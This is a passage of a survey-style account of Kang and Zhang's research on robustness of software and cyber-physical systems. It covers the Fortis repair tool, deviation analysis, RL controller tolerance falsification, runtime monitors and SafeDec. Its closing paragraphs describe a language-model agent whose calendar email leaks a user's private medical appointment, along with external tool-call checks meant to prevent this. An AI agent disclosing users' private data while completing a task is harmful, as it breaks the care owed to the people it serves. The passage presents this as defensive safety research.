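*Fortis* (Zhang, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that combines robustness analysis with repair. The tool computes which deviations a design tolerates and which it does not, and the designer picks the ones it should tolerate. Fortis then builds an environment with only those deviations and searches for a repair, using an existing program, Supremica, to synthesize the controllers. The designer can analyze the result and repeat the process.

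The therapy machine example has five low-cost events, two important behaviors and two essential ones, so priorities 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 6 and 18. In the published log, the value is 48, which is 2·18 + 2·6, so the design keeps all four behaviors. Its cost is 1, for disabling Enter.

According to the same log, the controller has 63 states and 130 transitions, for a machine with 22 states. A designer has to understand the repair before building it, and Zhang lists explaining synthesized repairs to users as an open research problem.

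Repair is also much slower than analysis. For a pump with three lines, Fortis computed robustness in 1.2 seconds but took 458 seconds to find a repair. It found no repair for a larger version of Voting-4 within 30 minutes, even with search heuristics. The Oyster card system, which tolerated no deviations in the earlier study, took 0.7 seconds to repair. All of these are simplified models, though Zhang's 2024 proposal named OpenEMR, a large real medical records system, as a stretch goal.

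### Weakening the property

Sometimes no controller can guarantee P, or the only ones that can are too expensive or disable functions that people need. For these cases Zhang proposed a second tactic, specification weakening. The designer looks for a weaker property P′ that P implies, then repairs the machine so that M′ ∥ E′ ⊨ P′.

Suppose the therapy machine must prevent both overdoses and underdoses. In the original design, a correction to electrons can cause an overdose and a correction to X-rays an underdose. A controller can wait for the beam setter to finish in both cases. It can also avoid observing one of the switches by allowing corrections in only one direction, or disable Up altogether. If the hospital decides that an occasional underdose is acceptable, the controller has to observe only one switch, and operators can still make both corrections. The design then tolerates more because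 an underdose no longer violates P′, although this does not help a patient who receives too little radiation.

In March 2024, weakening the requirements was still a plan. Researchers had methods for doing this in other notations, but Zhang needed a new one for safety properties written as labelled transition systems (LTSs). An undated project page on Zhang's work presents weakening and control as a pair, but CMU SoDA's *Publications*, a list of papers by Kang's research group up to 2025, has no title on weakening such properties.

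*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and Kang, 2024) describes a related method that might help. It generates a temporal-logic formula that is true of positive example traces and false of negative ones. The user can also constrain the formula, for instance to be as small as possible. A designer could in principle give it the newly acceptable traces as positive examples, although the method was built for learning specifications in general.

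### Deciding which deviations matter

Robustification needs δ as an input, so someone must first specify what could go wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this usually takes domain knowledge and that no tool can fully automate it. Fortis helps by listing deviations for the user to choose from, but only within the events and faults that someone has modeled. For the infusion pump, the researchers avoided choosing specific deviations by letting the operator perform actions in any order. This covers every operator error the model can express, but it requires a pump that is safe with any operator.

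Kang argued in 2021 that finding deviations should be a regular part of requirements engineering, and that other fields already have methods for it. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which safety engineers apply a fixed list of guide words to each statement about a system. For example, if the statement is that a network delivers messages with an average latency of 50 milliseconds, applying MORE gives a longer delay, and applying NOT gives a message that never arrives.

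Kang also recommends catalogs of known errors. Some categories of human error, such as omission and repetition, can be written directly as traces. Suppose a is one action in a task, and s₁ and s₂ are the actions before and after it. The expected sequence is s₁ a s₂, an omission produces s₁ s₂, and a repetition produces s₁ a a s₂. A program can apply these patterns to every step of a task. Security engineers have similar databases of common weaknesses and attacks. Kang notes that no catalog is guaranteed to be complete or to fit a particular system.

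The resulting list will usually be too long to act on. Kang therefore proposes that developers and other stakeholders review it together and separate the deviations the design must handle from those that are unlikely or matter less.

Two later projects automate parts of this work. CMU SoDA's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025) connects Fortis to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions. Engineers draw a model of their system, and the tool translates it for Fortis and classifies the deviations Fortis returns. The code repository, CMU SEI's *FASR*, includes a water tank example. In the safe trace, the controller turns the pump on, waits twice and turns it off, while in the unsafe trace it waits a third time instead of turning the pump off. The tool compares the two traces and reports the hazard as a failure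 to provide the action TurnPumpOff. *FASR*, a 2026 paper on the tool, describes this identification of unsafe actions as complete, which can hold only for hazards that the engineers' model can express.

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* uses a large language model to name deviations. The model receives the LTSs, a description of what their states and actions mean, and the relevant physical laws, and it lists the extra transitions that could really occur. A conventional algorithm then checks every combination of them. One test used a small factory cell with a machine and a buffer that holds one part. Its LTS lacks 101 possible transitions, which makes 2¹⁰¹ possible deviations, many physically absurd, such as an idle machine producing a part from nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed 18 transitions, and the existing controller tolerated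 15 of them together. It did not tolerate a failed unloading, in which the part stays in the buffer but the controller acts as if it had gone and lets in another. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the listed transitions, so a realistic fault the language model omits goes unchecked.

Kang suggests a monitor that watches the environment after deployment to handle deviations that nobody anticipated. If the monitor detects a deviation on the list, it starts the mechanism designed for it, such as switching to standby servers after a network failure. If the deviation is not on the list, the monitor takes a more drastic step, such as shutting the system down safely.

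## Systems with machine-learning components

Much research on reliable machine learning concerns the robustness of a model. Under one common definition, a classifier is robust if small changes to its input leave its output the same, so a vision model should still recognize a stop sign after someone alters a few pixels. Kang argued in 2021 that this research is important but cannot make a whole system robust on its own. The argument has three steps:

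1. Model robustness concerns small changes to a model's input.
2. Many models sit deep inside the machine and have no direct contact with the environment. Changes to their inputs begin in the world, for instance when snow falls, something knocks the camera, or an attacker tampers with the sign.
3. Engineers therefore cannot know which input changes to expect, or which ones matter, until they have identified the likely deviations in the environment.

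This determines where engineers should start, but they still need to check the model. Once snow is on the list, they have to find out how it changes the image and how the model responds.

Many new robots use foundation models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and instructions into actions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) considers these networks too large for current verification tools, so it moves the safety-critical decisions into a smaller, separate part that can be verified. This part relies on a few sensor readings, such as laser-measured distances. Choosing which object to approach takes vision and language, but a distance reading is enough to tell whether moving forward would cause a collision. A proof about the smaller part can cover far more situations than any list of weather conditions, but it still depends on accurate readings. If fog causes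 the sensor to miss an obstacle, the robot hits it even though the proof remains valid. Kang's third step therefore applies to the sensor even when engineers have verified this part of the model.

A model can also pass its tests at launch and cause harm later, because its decisions change the environment. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which Kang co-wrote, gives the example of a bank whose model initially approves loans at equal rates for two groups. Rejected applicants try other lenders, each credit check lowers their scores, and the gap between the groups grows. The paper's method simulates many such histories under different settings of the system and its environment, then ranks the settings by their effect on long-term fairness.

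Kang's runtime monitor has prepared responses for listed deviations and a fail-safe for all others. Such a monitor is harder to build for a system that relies on cameras. A car might slow down in snow that its designers expected, and pull over when it encounters something they did not expect. A monitor can log a failed node in a computer network, but a car's monitor would first have to recognize the snow in camera images, which probably requires another learned model with its own errors.

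### From traces to parameters

The discrete method finds the tolerated deviations by exploring every state of M and E, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) has no state diagram to explore. RL develops a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, often as a neural network that maps measurements such as position and speed to an action. The physical world is also partly random, so the same action in the same state can have different results. Kang acknowledged in 2021 that the trace method did not cover random environments, and Zhang's 2024 proposal limited the method to conventional software. Traces would also describe deviations poorly here, because two drives hardly ever produce exactly the same sequence of positions and almost every drive would count as unexpected.

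*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes deviations as changes to numerical parameters instead. Its main example is CarRun, a simulated car that must stay between two boundaries without going too fast. The car's two parameters, a speed multiplier and a steering multiplier, determine how strongly it responds to the controller's commands. Changing them imitates a real car that responds differently from the simulated one.

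The requirement is a formula in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a notation for properties of quantities that change over time:

□(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂)

Here □ means "at every moment", y is the car's sideways position, v is its velocity, and C₁ and C₂ are the limits. STL can also express deadlines, such as stopping within three seconds, which are hard to encode in training rewards.

An STL formula gives each run a score, ρ, as well as a verdict. For CarRun, ρ is the smallest value that C₁ − |y| or C₂ − |v| reaches during the run. If the car gets as close as 0.2 to the position limit and 0.5 to the speed limit, but no closer, the score is 0.2. A negative score means the car broke a limit. The STL literature calls this score "robustness", although it describes a single run rather than a design.

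Let π be the controller, δ a list of parameter values, and E_δ the car and its surroundings with those values. The nominal values are δ₀. The tolerance of π is the largest set Δ such that

ρ(φ, σ) ≥ 0 for every δ in Δ and every trajectory σ of E_δ ∥ π,

where φ is the requirement and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

This standard is strict because a parameter setting fails whether it leads to a crash in one run out of a million or in every second run. Zhang and colleagues leave probabilistic versions to future work. Δ is a single set, unlike the safety envelope, because each δ passes or fails on its own. Weak steering combined with high speed is another δ to test. Parameter values stay fixed during a run, so a fault that appears halfway through would need its own parameter.

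### Searching for the smallest violation

Computing Δ would require proving that no trajectory violates φ under any deviation δ in the set, even though the neural network is opaque and the environment is partly random. The set could also have an irregular shape or consist of separate pieces. Zhang and colleagues consider this computation intractable, so they start from an estimate of Δ and look for a counterexample, a task they call tolerance falsification.

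They look for the counterexample closest to the nominal values. If Γ(δ) is the lowest score of any trajectory under δ, the problem is to

minimize ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0.

Zhang and colleagues focus on small deviations because these are more likely to occur, nobody designs a controller for arbitrarily large ones, and retraining is expensive. They therefore argue that engineers should deal with the nearest failures first. Finding those failures requires a measure of distance, which the 2020 definition did not use. Distance is easier to define for physical quantities than for operator errors, but a small change in wind is not necessarily as likely as an equally small change in gravity. They use straight-line distance on normalized parameters and plan to try alternatives.

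The search has two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes a batch of parameter settings.
2. For each setting, the lower layer runs simulations to find the trajectory with the lowest score.
3. The upper layer rates each setting by that score and its distance from δ₀, then uses the ratings to choose the next batch.

Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that concentrates its samples around the best candidates found so far. It needs only simulation results, so the controller can remain a black box.

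Existing tools can run a one-layer search, which minimizes the sum of distance and score. This favors severe violations over small deviations. For instance, a deviation at distance 0.1 with a score of −0.01 has a total of 0.09, while one at distance 0.4 with a score of −0.5 has a total of −0.1. The search would select the second, although the designer wants to find the first.

Zhang and colleagues also added a heuristic to the upper layer. RL controllers tend to overfit to the simulator that trained them, so a controller's behavior may start to change before it breaks a rule. The heuristic compares the worst trajectory under δ, written Tr_δ, with the worst one under nominal conditions, using cosine similarity:

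(Tr_δ · Tr_δ₀) / (‖Tr_δ‖ ‖Tr_δ₀‖)

A value near 1 means that the two trajectories are much alike. CarRun's nominal parameters are 20.0 and 0.5, apparently for speed and steering in that order, although the paper's labels are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues compare two deviations:

| | First deviation | Second deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16.566 and 0.409 | 15.136 and 0.447 |
| Distance from nominal | 0.190 | 0.184 |
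| Lowest STL score | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Similarity to nominal trajectory | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The car stays within its limits in both cases, and the distances and scores are almost equal, but the similarity values differ more. Under the first deviation, the car already drives differently, so the heuristic guides the search in that direction.

### Results on six simulated systems

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on six systems. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, they varied the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the pushing force. They varied wind, turbulence and gravity in LunarLander, and the car's response to commands in CarCircle and CarRun. For the adaptive cruise control system, they varied the vehicle's mass and the acceleration limits of the car in front, and for the water tank, they varied the flow in and out.

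Each method had three runs per system, with 10,000 simulations per run. The two-layer search divided these into 100 parameter settings with 100 simulations each. The table gives the distance of the smallest violation, with the total number of violations from all three runs in brackets:

| System | One-layer | Two-layer | Two-layer with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.300 (90) | 0.285 (69) | 0.256 (79) |
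| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 (74) | 0.020 (84) |
| CarCircle | 0.143 (11) | 0.102 (22) | 0.068 (57) |
| CarRun | 0.191 (25) | 0.161 (68) | 0.156 (109) |
| Cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 (43) | 0.138 (110) |
| Water tank | 0.299 (300) | 0.296 (54) | 0.319 (45) |

The plain two-layer search found a smaller violation than the one-layer search in all four systems where both gave results. The one-layer tool could not represent the parameters for cruise control. The heuristic reduced the minimum further in four of the six systems and increased it in the other two. Some differences are small, such as 0.161 against 0.156 for CarRun, and with only three runs they could be due to chance.

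The water tank is the weakest case for the new method. The one-layer search found 300 violations, while the two-layer versions found 54 and 45, and its smallest violation was only 1% farther from nominal than the best. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two-layer search takes many samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, where violations can be rare. An engineer who wanted many failure examples for retraining would have done better with the one-layer search on this system.

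In LunarLander, the one-layer search found no violation in 30,000 simulations, yet the other methods found violations very close to the nominal values. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no violation exists, and Zhang's objection that ordinary testing often gives no guarantee when it finds nothing applies here too. When a search does find violations, the smallest one gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest violation. Any violation found is solid evidence about the simulated system, but whether the real system would also fail depends on the simulator and the choice of parameters.

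These experiments do not test Kang's examples of snow and tampering, because none of their parameters affects a camera image. Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with VerifAI, an earlier toolkit that varies conditions such as brightness to find failures caused by a learned vision model. Their definition is broader because it allows any deviation that a parameter can represent.

### Monitoring and enforcement since 2024

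In 2025 and 2026, Kang and co-authors turned from measuring tolerance to monitoring and enforcing requirements while a system runs. One obstacle was that many robots work directly from images, while STL formulas refer to numbers such as position and speed. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) proposed Embedding Temporal Logic to specify what such a robot should do, and used it to steer robot planning. An embedding is the list of numbers that a pretrained network assigns to an image, and similar scenes tend to have embeddings close together. An engineer can define "the gripper is not holding the object" with reference images, and treat it as true whenever the current image's embedding is within a distance ε of a reference image's embedding.

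*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built with the logic. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427 over four frames. The monitor raises an alert at the last frame, when the gripper grasps the object.

The choice of ε determines how many events the monitor misses. One method records the largest distance at which the condition was actually true in each of n calibration runs. It then sets ε to the k-th smallest of these values, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and α is the accepted error rate. With 19 runs and an α of 0.1, k is 18. In a simulated navigation task, the method raised the share of real events that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

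The method guarantees a detection rate only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. An environmental deviation can violate this condition. For example, if the calibration images contain no snow, the guarantee no longer holds when snow falls, which is when the kind of monitor Kang proposed would be most useful.

On recordings of real robots, the monitor's F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms and is 1 at best, averaged 0.81. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, scored 0.39. The test covered only five tasks, and the Qwen model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current vision-language models would do. The monitor also performs worse when the pretrained network does not distinguish well between different stages of a task.

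*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, ICML 2026) enforces signal temporal logic (STL) rules instead of only monitoring them. It applies to pretrained robot navigation policies, which assign a probability to each possible action and use those probabilities to choose one. SafeDec predicts where each action would take the robot and checks that position against the rules. The hard version gives any action predicted to break a rule a probability of zero, while the soft version makes safer actions more likely without excluding any.

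The researchers tested three policies in simulated homes, averaging results over 200 episodes. Without SafeDec, the policies kept out of forbidden zones in 72% to 77% of runs. The soft version raised this to between 83% and 93%, and the hard version to 100%. The hard version also lowered the robots' task success rate by 10 percentage points for one policy and 1 for another.

According to the published abstract, SafeDec's actions "provably satisfy STL specifications under assumed dynamics", so the guarantee holds only if the robot moves as SafeDec predicts. *SafeDec* reports that compliance under the hard version fell to between 95.5% and 97% when the researchers added random errors of about 1 centimeter and 1 degree per step, and describes this as graceful degradation. By the strict definition of tolerance, the system does not tolerate errors of that size, because some runs break the rule.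 The tests cover only rules that must hold at every moment, not deadlines or sequences of tasks.

Kang has also worked on language-model agents, which use tools such as email and calendars. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that resolves a calendar conflict and then emails colleagues about the change, revealing that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. They use STPA, the hazard analysis behind FASR, to derive rules for the agent's tools. One rule forbids emails containing information that should be kept from the recipient, and another requires the agent to notify every attendee after changing an event. A separate program would check each tool call before it runs, so safety would not depend on the language model following instructions.

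Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the tools and messages. The analysis quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were left out. With the rules included, it found none in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule events and email participants. They did not compute which deviations an agent tolerates, and they had planned but not yet built the program that would check a real agent's tool calls.
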